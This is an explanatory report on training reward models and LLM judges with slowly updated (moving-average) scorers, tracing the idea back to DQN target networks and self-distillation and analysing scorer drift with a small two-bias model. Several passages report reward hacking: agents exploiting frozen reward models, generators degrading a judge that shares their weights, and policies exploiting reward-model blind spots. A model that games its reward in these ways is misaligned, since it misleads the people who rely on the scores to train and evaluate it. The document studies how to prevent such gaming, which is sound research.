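# Slowly updated scorers in the reinforcement-learning training of reward models and judges

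## The training loop and the problem of a scorer that moves

A slowly updated scorer is a lagging copy of a neural network that is still in training, and it supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning. It receives no training signal of its own, and its weights change only when the training program periodically mixes in some of the other model's weights. This is meant to keep the scoring standard fairly steady when the scorer and the model being trained are the same network or closely related ones.

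In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an output, which receives a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. For a video game or an arithmetic problem, the reward can come from a score counter or an answer key. Essays and photo descriptions have neither, so the reward usually comes from a second model trained to score them.

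### Rewards that come from a model

The older substitute is a reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed first learning from a user's feedback what to achieve, then learning by reinforcement how to achieve it. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the common design for text, a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked one as better. If r_c is its number for the chosen answer and r_r its number for the rejected one, training minimises −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The formula uses only the difference between the two numbers, so a score of 6 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

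A generative judge is an ordinary language model given written grading instructions. It writes out its verdict, often with an explanation. It needs no extra layer or preference data, so any capable model can serve as the judge, including the one being trained.

A rubric splits the verdict into weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) have the judge score each criterion 0 or 1, then divide the weighted sum by the total weight, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. Rubrics are attractive, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because they give nearly verifiable criteria for prompts that have no clearly verifiable answer.

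A critique is free text about what is wrong with an answer and perhaps how to fix it. Training a model to write good critiques requires some way of turning that text into a number.

Much of the recent work in this area trains with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one prompt the program samples a group of N outputs, scores each, and converts every reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

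Suppose five outputs score 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation 2, so the advantages are −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The update then makes the last two outputs more probable and the first two less so. Two brakes are usual: a clip on how far one update can change the probability of a token, and a penalty for straying from a reference model. (The formula printed by Ji and colleagues subtracts the group's maximum instead of its mean. This is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it would give no output a positive advantage.)

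*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies GRPO to a model that writes feedback on fiction, and notes that GRPO needs no separate critic model. "Critic" there has its older meaning, a network that estimates future reward, but papers on critiques often use the word for the model that writes them. To avoid confusion, this report uses "feedback provider" for any model that produces critiques, rubrics or judgments about the policy's answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) already uses the term for the source of critiques.

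### A loop with a critique in the middle

The following loop is a simplified form of several published ones.

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. The feedback provider takes the prompt and y₀ and writes a group of N critiques.
3. The policy revises y₀ once under each critique, which gives the revisions y₁ to y_N.
4. The scorer S grades y₀ and every revision. The reward for critique i is the gain, S(y_i) − S(y₀).
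5. GRPO turns the N rewards into advantages and updates the feedback provider.
6. The program updates the scorer by some rule, or leaves it alone.

The scorer is the set of weights that produces the reward. The online model is the model that receives gradient updates and that the scorer follows, which in this loop is the feedback provider. The policy may also be learning. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy with GRPO on the scores of its revisions, while *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to produce something like the better revision directly.

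All the critiques in a group concern the same y₀, so subtracting S(y₀) lowers every reward in the group by the same amount and does not affect the advantages. It does make the training log easier to read, because a gain of zero then means that the critique left the score unchanged. Other rewards have the same basic structure. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several revisions per critique and rewards the critique according to how they compare with the first answer in preference judgments. Li and colleagues use a logarithmic gain because, they argue, the last flaws are the hardest to find. Leaving out their small smoothing constant, the reward for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is about twelve times as large as the reward for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15.

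Gain is an imperfect measure of a critique even when the scorer is perfect. A capable policy may improve its answer while ignoring the critique, and a sound critique may fail because the policy cannot carry it out. Kim and colleagues tested this by swapping one model at a time. Larger critique writers produced critiques that looked better in isolation but yielded little extra gain on average, whereas a larger revising model gained clearly more from the same critiques. They therefore use a judge's assessment of the whole exchange as the reward. The judge considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. The plain gain is enough for what follows, since a moving scorer disturbs either reward.

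Li and colleagues take their scores from a reward model outside the training loop. Often no outside model is good enough or cheap enough, so developers take the scorer from the model family already being trained. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge instead of a stronger, more expensive model. In the critique loop, the natural candidate is the feedback provider itself, given a grading prompt, because it is reasonable to guess that a model trained to find faults will also grade well.

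### Three simple scorers and their troubles

A **permanently frozen scorer** is a copy of the feedback provider that is made once, before training, and never updated. The same answer therefore gets the same score at step 10 and step 10,000, apart from any randomness in the judge's sampling. *Grad2Reward* defends its frozen judge on the ground that it keeps the supervision consistent.

Consistency also gives the policy and the feedback provider unlimited time to find the scorer's mistakes. Leike and colleagues write that when the reward model does not train in parallel, the agent "learns to exploit reward models that are frozen". They cite work on Atari games in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model climbed while its actual game score plummeted. Without further user feedback, the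 loopholes the agent had found stayed open.

The 2018 work addressed this by collecting human feedback throughout training and continuing to train the reward model on it. The training loop cannot change these human labels, so they provide an external source of correction. Copying weights from a sibling network adds no such labels. The 2018 observation is therefore a good argument against freezing the scorer, but a much weaker one for any particular way of updating it.

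A frozen scorer also goes out of date. Li and colleagues describe how a policy's errors change as it learns, from coarse mistakes to subtle ones that are hard to locate. They discuss a frozen critique writer, whose advice becomes redundant or even misleading, but the same reasoning applies to grading. A rubric judge whose criteria once separated poor answers from adequate ones will eventually mark every item as satisfied for every answer in the group. The rewards are then all equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

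If the scorer uses **the feedback provider's current weights**, one network does both jobs, so the scorer is never out of date. The drawback is that step 5 of the loop also changes the scorer that step 4 will use next time.

If an update raises every score by one point, GRPO's advantages stay the same, but a change that affects some answers more than others does not cancel. For example, suppose the five revisions again have scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and an update to the feedback provider adds five points to any revision with bullet points, which only the two weakest have. The scores become 8, 10, 6, 7 and 9, and the advantages become 0, 1.41, −1.41, −0.71 and 0.71. The critique behind the second revision was below average before the update and is now reinforced most strongly. If that critique included a request for bullet points, the next update will make such requests more common, and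 it may shift the grading further in the same direction. This is scorer drift, in which scores for the same answers move away from true quality, and it happens here while the rewards in the training log keep rising.

In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with itself as judge. In one run the judge stayed fixed at the starting weights, and in the other it changed along with the model. They hypothesized that the changing judge would create non-stationary targets and possibly unstable feedback. The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the fixed judge and by 0.0033 with the changing one. This is consistent with the hypothesis but only weak support for it, because the loss measures how well the model fits each judge's rankings, not how good its answers are.

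The program keeps a separate scorer and overwrites it with a full copy of the online model's weights every H updates. Between copies the scorer is fixed, so updates to the online model don't immediately change the scores it is trained on. Each copy, however, applies the effect of H updates all at once. A critique strategy that earned high rewards before a copy may earn average ones after it, with no intermediate scorers for the online model to learn from. If a gain is calculated from one score before the copy and one after it, it compares scores from two different scorers. A smaller H reduces the change at each copy but brings back the problems of scoring with current weights, while a larger H brings back those of a frozen scorer.

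### Why stopping the gradients is not enough

A common first reaction is to block gradients through the scorer, so that the program treats the score as a constant when it works out how to change the weights. Otherwise, if the score is a smooth function of the weights, the optimiser could raise the reward by altering the scorer directly. In GRPO on text, blocking these gradients takes almost no extra work, because the update works through the probabilities of the sampled tokens and the reward enters only as a multiplier.

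Stopping gradients along one path to the scorer's weights does not block gradients that reach them by another. For example, if one network both writes critiques and grades revisions, the gradient from the critique's tokens changes the weights that produce the next grade.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, isolated this effect in models that generate images and can also judge them. The reward was the model's own score for "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt, and no run passed gradients through that reward. The judge used either the weights being trained, which it shared with the generator, or the original weights. The generator was trained the same way in both conditions. Before training, they assembled a fixed set of good and bad image representations, paired by prompt, and the judge scored this set at every checkpoint. With the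 original weights, its AUC, which is the chance of ranking a good example above a bad one, stayed at 0.812. With shared weights it fell to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. Because the test set never changed, the decline must have come from changes in the judge. The size of the drop may not carry over to text, since these are image models with a particular kind of sharing, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to images.

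Freezing the judge in that experiment kept its weights from changing, but the generator still learned to exploit it. A scorer therefore needs its own stored weights, which take up memory for one more model but require no gradients or optimiser state. It also needs a rule that changes those weights more gradually than overwriting them would.

### The moving average and its lag

The rule in question is the exponential moving average (EMA). At each scorer update the program applies this to every weight:

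scorer ← m × scorer + (1 − m) × online model

The momentum coefficient m is the share of its old weights that the scorer keeps. The synchronisation interval H is the number of online-model updates between two scorer updates. Ji and colleagues define their captioning method with both settings and note that the simple choices are special cases. The scorer is frozen when m = 1, while m = 0 makes each update a full copy of the online model. With full copies, the scorer uses the current weights if H = 1 and a periodic copy if H is larger. Many reinforcement-learning papers use τ for 1 − m, so τ = 0.005 means m = 0.995. They use the rule mostly for target networks, which are lagged copies of a value network that supply its regression targets.

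If the online model jumps to a new position and stays there, a scorer with m = 0.99 covers 1% of the remaining distance at each update. It is halfway there after 69 updates and 90% of the way after about 230.

In practice the online model keeps moving, and the scorer never arrives. The distance by which its weights trail is the lag, which can be counted in training steps or measured as a distance between parameters. Ji and colleagues derive a bound on it. Let each online update move the weights by at most δ. Between two scorer updates the gap can grow by at most Hδ, and each scorer update then shrinks it to m times its size. If both models start from the same weights, the gap just after an update can therefore never exceed

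mHδ / (1 − m)

For m = 0.99 and H = 1 this is 99δ. If the online model moves steadily in a straight line, the scorer eventually trails it by 99 updates. Copying the full model every 200 updates gives about the same average lag, but the lag rises from 0 to 199 updates and then drops back to 0. Each copy moves the scorer by 200 updates' worth of change at once, while the moving average moves it by about one update's worth at a time.

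When the online model moves steadily like this, the averaged scorer moves at the same speed, with a delay. It is slow only in responding to sudden changes. If the online model's grading steadily gets worse, the scorer's will too, about 99 updates later. The bound also limits only how the weights change, not the judgments they produce, and Ji and colleagues state that it does not guarantee better rubrics or better grading. In their system, the online model is the policy that writes the captions, and the network that trails it writes and applies the rubrics. They hold that network fixed while it writes a rubric and scores one group of captions, so that all the rewards in the group come from the same measure. Holding the scorer fixed in this way also makes sense in the critique loop.

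The word "momentum" needs care, because optimisers have a momentum of their own. Adam and its variants keep an exponential moving average of past gradients, which Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, write as

m ← β × m + (1 − β) × current gradient

Here m is the running average and β is the coefficient, so m has a different meaning. Optimiser momentum averages gradients and helps determine the online model's next update. The scorer's momentum averages the online model's past weights, and it affects later training only through the rewards. A run normally uses both, so "momentum: 0.99" in a configuration file could refer to either.

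## Target networks and slow teachers, from which the technique comes

Well before language models began to grade text, researchers had trained models against measures that changed as the model did. Reinforcement learning for games and self-supervised image recognition arrived at much the same remedy, a lagging copy of the weights. The copy estimates future reward in deep Q-learning, while in image recognition it produces predictions or features for another network to match. Neither field used the copy as a judge, so some of their results may depend on conditions that a judge does not meet.

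### The bootstrapped target

Q-learning trains a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the program computes a target

y = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

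and moves Q(s, a) towards y. The reward r is an observation, but the rest of the target is the network's own estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

When Q is a neural network rather than a table, updating the value of one state-action pair can also change the values of others. Suppose Q(s, a) is 10, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best value in s′ is 12. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the update raises Q(s, a). But s and s′ may be consecutive frames of a game that look almost the same, and the same update may raise the best value in s′ to 13. The target for this transition is then 12.7, although the agent has observed nothing new. Stopping the gradient through y does not prevent this, just as it does not for a judge that shares its weights with the model in training.

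### Periodic copies and soft updates

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues (2015), which learned to play Atari games from the screen image, uses a second set of weights, the target network, to compute the training target y. DQN periodically copies all of the online network's weights into the target network, so an update that inflates the value of the next state s′ doesn't affect the targets until the next copy.

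DQN also has a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. The program samples from it at random so that consecutive updates do not all come from the same moment of play. Mnih and colleagues tested the replay buffer and the target network on five games, training for 10 million frames with several learning rates and reporting the best average score.

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
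|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7446.6 | 4102.8 | 2867.7 | 1453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2894.4 | 822.6 | 1003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

With replay, the target network raised the score in all five games, by a fifth in Enduro and by a factor of 3.5 in Seaquest. Replay improved the score more than the target network did in four of the five.

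Later papers give different copy intervals. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) puts it at 10,000 training steps of the network, while *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) gives 2,000 or 2,500 gradient steps for DQN and a successor. DQN makes one weight update for every four actions, so one figure is probably in actions and the other in updates. Anyone who borrows a value of H from a paper should check which unit it uses.

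*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) replaced the periodic copy with a soft update. Its algorithm, DDPG, controls simulated robots and vehicles. DDPG trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value, and it keeps a slow copy of each. After every step, it updates both copies by the exponential moving average, with a small τ and so an m close to 1. Without target networks, DDPG learned very poorly in many environments, and the critic trained consistently only when both the actor and the critic had slow copies. Lillicrap and colleagues expected the delay to slow learning, since new value estimates take longer to reach the targets, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this. Simulations in *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) showed a similar trade-off on simpler problems, with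 slower progress at the very beginning and then smaller errors and lower variance.

### A case where copying only slows the divergence

A well-known teaching example has two states and a single weight w. The estimated value of state 1 is w and that of state 2 is 2w. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2, and the program updates only state 1. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is w = 0.

Without a target network, an update with step size α is

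w ← w + α(2γw − w)

At γ = 0.9 the target is 1.8w, which is always further from zero than w. With α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

Now freeze the target at the old weight. It becomes a constant, 2γ × old w, and the updates converge on it like any ordinary regression. Each complete fit therefore gives

w = 2γ × old w

or 1.8 times the old weight. The program copies this into the target network, and the next fit ends 1.8 times higher again. With a copy every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold in the time it took the plain version to grow 2,200-fold. That is a large improvement, but after 1,000 updates w has still grown about 357-fold. Between copies, the training loss falls nicely every time.

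A soft update has the same problem. With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.005, w eventually grows by about 0.37% per update, doubling roughly every 190 updates. Any τ above zero causes this kind of growth. At τ = 0 the growth stops, but only because the target stays at its initial wrong value.

Different data does help. Suppose the episode ends in state 2 with reward 0, and the program updates state 2 as often as state 1. A complete fit must now bring both w close to 1.8 × old w and 2w close to 0. The least-squares compromise is w = 0.36 × old w, so the error shrinks by almost two thirds at every copy. The problem in the example came from the missing observations rather than the target network, and no setting of H or τ could have supplied them.

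### When a target network secures convergence

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) treats training with a target network as a mixture of two procedures. With H = 1 it is ordinary bootstrapping, and as H grows it approaches a complete fit to each frozen target. The paper's convergence proof for a fixed step size requires that a complete fit bring the weights closer to the solution. If it does, a small enough step size and a large enough H can stabilise training that would otherwise diverge. The two-state example fails because a complete fit multiplies the error by 1.8, which violates the proof's condition.

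Updating the target network less often can make a diverging problem converge. Fellows and colleagues ran Baird's counterexample, a small problem built to make bootstrapping diverge, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The weights diverged when the target network was updated every 1, 5 or 10 steps and converged when it was updated every 500 steps or more. A designer who tried only the short intervals would have concluded that target networks do not work on this problem.

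Fellows and colleagues also prove that a suitable regulariser can make their condition hold without changing the solution, but in the two-state example their regulariser satisfies the condition only at settings where the fit between copies itself diverges. A plain penalty of strength η on the online weight's squared distance from the frozen weight changes the growth factor from 1.8 to (1.8 + η)/(1 + η). This is above 1 for every η, so the penalty slows the divergence but does not stop it.

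*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a more precise condition for linear models, where the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The condition uses the worst-case growth rate of the complete-fit procedure over every sequence of action choices that the maximum in the target might produce. If that rate is below one, Q-learning converges to the exact solution for all sufficiently long copy intervals and all sufficiently small positive values of τ. Intermediate settings have no such guarantee, and lengthening the interval does not always improve stability.

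*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) uses examples to reach a compatible conclusion. A target network makes Q-learning converge on Baird's problem but is not sufficient on another small problem, so the proposed algorithm also truncates the value estimates. According to Lee, the resulting guarantee still leaves an error that depends on how well the features can represent the true values.

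If Q is a table, training always converges when each fit is complete, so the remaining question is how many updates to spend on each fit. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, prove that a constant interval between copies is wasteful. Early on, the estimates are so wrong that even a rough fit improves them, so frequent copies work well. Near the solution, the noise from a rough fit outweighs the remaining improvement. In their analysis, the interval should grow by a factor of γ^(−2/3) per copy, which at γ = 0.99 means doubling about every 100 copies. Compared with the best constant interval, this removes a logarithmic factor from the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. Their experiments on a grid world and a lunar-landing game are consistent with this analysis. Short constant intervals sometimes failed entirely, medium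 ones learned quickly but levelled off, and long ones succeeded slowly.

### Dropping the target network, or working around its lag

A lagging copy of the network is one way to stabilise bootstrapping, but deep Q-learning can now work without one. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced PQN, which has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. PQN relies mainly on LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread for each input. This bounds the size of the layer's output for any state, which limits how much an update on one state can inflate the value estimate of another. Gallici and colleagues prove that, in a wide enough network, LayerNorm together with a penalty on large weights makes training converge. On Baird's counterexample, most of the benefit came from LayerNorm. They recommend using the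 penalty sparingly because a strong one pulls the solution towards zero.

PQN also collects experience from many copies of the game in parallel. With 400 million frames per game, it matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a more complex successor to DQN, in about a fiftieth of the time. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it reached 16% of the maximum score, compared with 15.3% for PPO, a standard algorithm that does not use Q-learning.

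PQN's targets also contain more observed reward than DQN's, which partly replaces the slow copy. PQN uses λ-returns, which blend one-step targets with targets that add up several real rewards before adding an estimate. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains that λ = 0 is close to ordinary Q-learning, while λ = 1 uses the full return to the end of the episode, with no bootstrapping. In Gallici and colleagues' tests on ten Atari games, λ = 0.65 did best and clearly beat λ = 0.

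Most value-based methods still use target networks, but the lag has a drawback. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) tracked DQN's weights between copies to the target network on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. Some updates therefore push a value in a direction that the next copy will reverse.

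This method keeps the slow target but chooses which transitions to train on. It samples twice as many as it needs, computes a target from each network, and keeps the half on which the two targets align best. If the current estimate is 5, a slow target of 7 and an online target of 8 would both raise it, the slow one by less, so the transition gets the full alignment score of 1. With a slow target of 9 and an online target of 7, the score is 0.5 because the slow target overshoots the online one. With a slow target of 7 and an online target of 4, the score is 0.25 because one would raise the estimate and the other would lower it.

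The selection raised the peak score in eight of ten Atari games, with a median gain of 38%, and added about 3% to the running time. Doubling the batch size without the selection had little effect. On six continuous-control tasks, which use soft updates, the average area under the learning curve rose from 0.640 to 0.705. The selection also made a long interval less harmful. When Pleiss and colleagues made the interval ten times longer on the small games, DQN's area under the curve fell from 0.292 to 0.226, while the version with selection fell only from 0.420 to 0.411.

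Applying the same filter to a judge would mean trusting rewards on which the scorer and the online model agree. Pleiss and colleagues warn that the two networks derive from the same earlier network and can agree because they err in the same direction. In Q-learning, later rewards can expose a shared mistake, but a pair of judges that receives no outside evidence has no equivalent check.

### Slow teachers in image recognition

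Self-distillation trains a network, the student, to match the outputs of a teacher made from the student's own weights. Tarvainen and Valpola's Mean Teacher (2017) used this method to learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The student and teacher receive differently distorted versions of each image. The student's loss has one term for classifying the labelled images correctly and another for matching the teacher's outputs on all the images. The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. The teacher tends to predict better than the student because averaging smooths out the noise of individual updates. Tarvainen and Valpola kept the average's decay rate, m, at 0.99 early in training, when the student improves fast and its old weights are soon out of date, and raised it to 0.999 later.

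Momentum contrast, or MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), trains an image encoder without labels. The online encoder learns to turn a view of an image into a vector that matches the vector of another view of the same image and differs from thousands of vectors for other images. Storing those vectors in a queue takes little compute, but they come from different versions of the encoder and are not comparable if it changes quickly. MoCo therefore computes them with a slow copy, which keeps a fraction m of its old weights at each update and takes the rest from the online encoder. In one ablation, a linear classifier trained on the finished features reached 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet at m = 0.9, 57.8% at 0.99, 59.0% at 0.999 and 58.9% at 0.9999. At m = 0, training failed to converge.

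With nothing to push different images apart, a network could satisfy a matching objective by giving the same output for every image. Researchers call this collapse. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) has no such push and still avoids it. Its online network has an extra module, the predictor, which tries to predict the output of a slow target network for another view of the image. The classifier accuracy was 72.5% at m = 0.99 but 0.3% when the target copied the online network at every step. A target that stayed at its random starting weights gave 18.8%. (The BYOL paper writes τ for the share of old weights kept, the opposite of the reinforcement-learning convention.)

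Chen and He's SimSiam (2020) showed that a network can avoid collapse without a moving average. SimSiam uses the same current weights on both sides, keeps a predictor on one side, and stops the gradient on the other. Its accuracy was 67.7% with the stopped gradient and 0.1% without it. A later version of the BYOL paper showed that BYOL could also recover most of its accuracy without a moving average if the predictor was trained faster. The slow copy still helped, since after long training BYOL was about three percentage points ahead of SimSiam.

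SimSiam's result seems at odds with Chen and Pan's, whose image judge got steadily worse at ranking even though no gradient passed through the reward. The two experiments had different requirements. SimSiam needed features that distinguish images, and many quite different feature sets can do this. Chen and Pan's judge had to rank good images above bad ones, an ability a judge can lose without collapsing to a constant.

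### How much of this applies to a judge

The mechanical benefits of target networks and slow teachers carry over to scorers. A scorer with its own slowly updated weights delays the effect of an update on the next rewards, just as a target network does. Holding the scorer fixed while it grades a group keeps the scores comparable, much as MoCo's slowly updated encoder keeps its vectors comparable.

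*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives evidence that slow copies also work in the reinforcement learning of language models, at least in another role. The policy is usually penalized for straying from a fixed reference model, which the paper replaces with a moving average of the policy. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move, whereas a moving one mainly limits how fast. Let η be the share of old weights kept at each update of the average, α the step size, β the strength of the penalty and λ_max its largest curvature. If the gradient and the curvature of the penalty are treated as nearly constant, the reference's lag behind the policy stays stable when αβλ_max < 1 + η, though it can oscillate when αβλ_max is above η. Together with a better estimator of the penalty, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8%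 to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, whose questions the model answered with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 29.7% to 45.8%. In these experiments the slow copy restrained the policy but did not supply the rewards, which Zhang and Ba describe as reliable.

The convergence results for Q-learning are much harder to transfer because they depend on the form of the target, r + γ × (own estimate). If the estimates are stored in a table and fitted completely to the targets before each copy, an error of size e in the old estimates becomes an error of at most γe in the new ones, because the observed rewards are right and the discount shrinks the error in the rest of the target. At γ = 0.9, 22 copies remove 90% of the initial error. If a judge learns to reproduce the scores of its own slow copy, its target has no r and no discount, so an error of size e stays the same size. Slow copying can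 keep such a judge near its starting point for a while, but it does not correct the judge's errors.

Mean Teacher is reassuring on this point only because its loss includes labels. MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam train without labels, but their reported accuracy comes from a classifier fitted afterwards on labelled images. A scorer's output goes straight into the reward, with no such step to correct a skewed standard.

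Adding some outside evidence is not enough either, because it has to cover the outputs that the scorer is getting wrong. In the two-state example, every target included a correct reward, but w still diverged because the program never checked the value of state 2. The analogue for a judge would be human labels that cover only short answers while the policy learns to write long ones.

The judging loop also differs from Q-learning in how errors feed back. In Q-learning, the online network imitates the target, so a target that is one point too high makes the estimate about one point too high. In the judging loop, the feedback provider learns to write critiques that the scorer rewards rather than to imitate the scorer, and its ability to grade changes as a side effect. A scorer's slight bias toward bullet points could therefore grow, fade or turn into something else by the time the feedback provider's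 weights are used to update the scorer. Any two-variable model of the scorer and feedback provider needs a coefficient for that effect, and the Q-learning theorems do not give its value.

Finally, a runaway value network is easy to notice because its estimates grow without limit. Rubric scores stay between 0 and 1, so they can look ordinary even when they rank the wrong answers first.

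## Which instabilities a slow scorer removes and which it only delays

A judge and a policy that train together can settle down, swing back and forth, or drift ever further from good judgment. Jean Michel Sarr describes these three outcomes in the essay *The Path Forward* and suggests updating the two at different rates as one possible way to stabilise them. The same outcomes are possible for a feedback provider and the scorer that follows it. A slow scorer stops the swings but only delays the drift, and it hinders a loop that would have settled down without it.

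### A model with two biases

The following model is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. It tracks a single bias, such as a tendency to overrate answers with bullet points. Let f be the number of undeserved points that the feedback provider would give a bulleted answer if it were grading, and s the number that the scorer gives. Each training step changes both:

f′ = f + η(g × s − f)

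s′ = m × s + (1 − m) × f′

In the first line, training against a scorer with bias s pulls the feedback provider's own bias towards g × s, and each update closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. For example, g is 1.2 if training against a scorer that adds one point would eventually produce a feedback provider that adds 1.2 points. The Q-learning theorems do not determine g. The second line is the usual moving average, applied after every update.

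Substituting the first line into the second gives a linear system with two growth factors, λ₁ and λ₂ (its eigenvalues). The biases die out only if both factors are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Their sum and product are

λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 − η + m + (1 − m)ηg

λ₁λ₂ = m(1 − η)

Subtracting the sum from the product and adding 1 gives

(λ₁ − 1)(λ₂ − 1) = (1 − m)η(1 − g)

If g is above 1 and m is below 1, the right-hand side is negative. One factor must then be above 1 and the other below 1, so the bias grows. The momentum coefficient m affects how fast the bias grows but not whether it does.

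The table gives results for η = 0.1 and three values of g.

| m | g = 1.2 | g = 0.5 | g = −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | doubles in 35 updates | halves in 14 | swings grow 1.6-fold per update |
| 0.9 | doubles in 69 | halves in 22 | halves in 7 |
| 0.99 | doubles in 384 | halves in 145 | halves in 12 |
| 0.999 | doubles in about 3,500 | halves in about 1,400 | halves in 16 |

### Drift that feeds on itself

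With g = 1.2, raising m from 0 to 0.99 makes the doubling time about eleven times as long, which can help a lot in a short run. If both models start with a bias of one point, 500 updates at m = 0 would multiply it about 20,000-fold, so in practice the scores hit their limits long before the end. At m = 0.99, the scorer finishes with a bias of about 2.4 points, even though the feedback provider has taken just as many training steps. But a run of 5,000 updates at m = 0.99 ends as badly as the 500-update run at m = 0.

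Full copies do no better. If the program copies the feedback provider into the scorer every H updates, each copy multiplies the scorer's bias by

g + (1 − g)(1 − η)^H

With g = 1.2 and H = 100, the bias grows by a factor of almost exactly 1.2 per copy, so it doubles in about 380 updates, close to the rate at m = 0.99. The two-state Q-learning example has the same equations with g = 1.8, which is why no copy interval could stabilize it.

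The growth stops only when m = 1, which freezes the scorer. The scorer's bias then stays at its starting value, and the feedback provider's bias settles at g times that value. The model understates the risk of freezing the scorer because it has no term for a policy that finds the scorer's other mistakes.

In *The Path Forward*, Sarr suggests a simple way that g could rise above 1. A judge slightly favours long answers, the policy writes longer ones, and the judge then trains on a set of answers in which long ones are more common. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found a related effect in reward models repeatedly retrained on the current policy's outputs. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the errors. False labels were not the cause in their controlled simulations,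 because the reward model trained on the true quality of each output. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality.

Their remedy adds a penalty that makes policy training account for how the policy's outputs will shift the reward model at the next retraining. It does not rely on a slow scorer. In the two-variable model, the penalty amounts to lowering g. Better grading data, or training that interferes less with grading, could also lower g. If g falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the bias shrinks at every m below 1.

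### Loops that would have recovered anyway

For g between 0 and 1, the feedback provider picks up only part of the scorer's bias, and the bias fades on its own. A slow scorer does harm in this case because the policy trains on biased rewards for longer. With g = 0.5, the bias takes 14 updates to halve at m = 0 and 145 at m = 0.99.

Some theory suggests that self-judging loops can be of this kind. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, for a sufficiently small learning-rate parameter, a quantity called the policy condition number stays bounded over successive rounds of self-rewarding training, and the influence of its starting value shrinks exponentially. This quantity differs from the bias in the model above, so the result does not imply that g is below 1 for any particular judge. But it is a reason not to assume that every loop without a slow scorer will run away.

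### Overcorrection

A negative g means that the feedback provider reacts against the scorer's bias. Suppose the scorer overrates bullet points, so the policy fills its answers with them. The feedback provider is rewarded for finding faults, so it learns to criticise bullet points, and its own grading could then become too hard on them. Once the scorer takes on the new weights, the policy stops using bullet points and the pressure reverses.

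At m = 0 the growth factor is 1 + η(g − 1). With η = 0.1 and g = −25 this is −1.6, so a bias of 1 point becomes −1.6, then 2.56, then about −4.1. At m = 0.9 the two growth factors are complex numbers of magnitude 0.9. The bias still swings, with a period of about 12 updates, but each swing is smaller than the last. Any m above about 0.14 is enough to make the swings shrink. The moving average removes this instability rather than only delaying it, because the scorer responds to only a small part of each overcorrection before the feedback provider reverses it.

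I chose −25 to make the effect obvious; at η = 0.1 the swings grow only if g is below −19.

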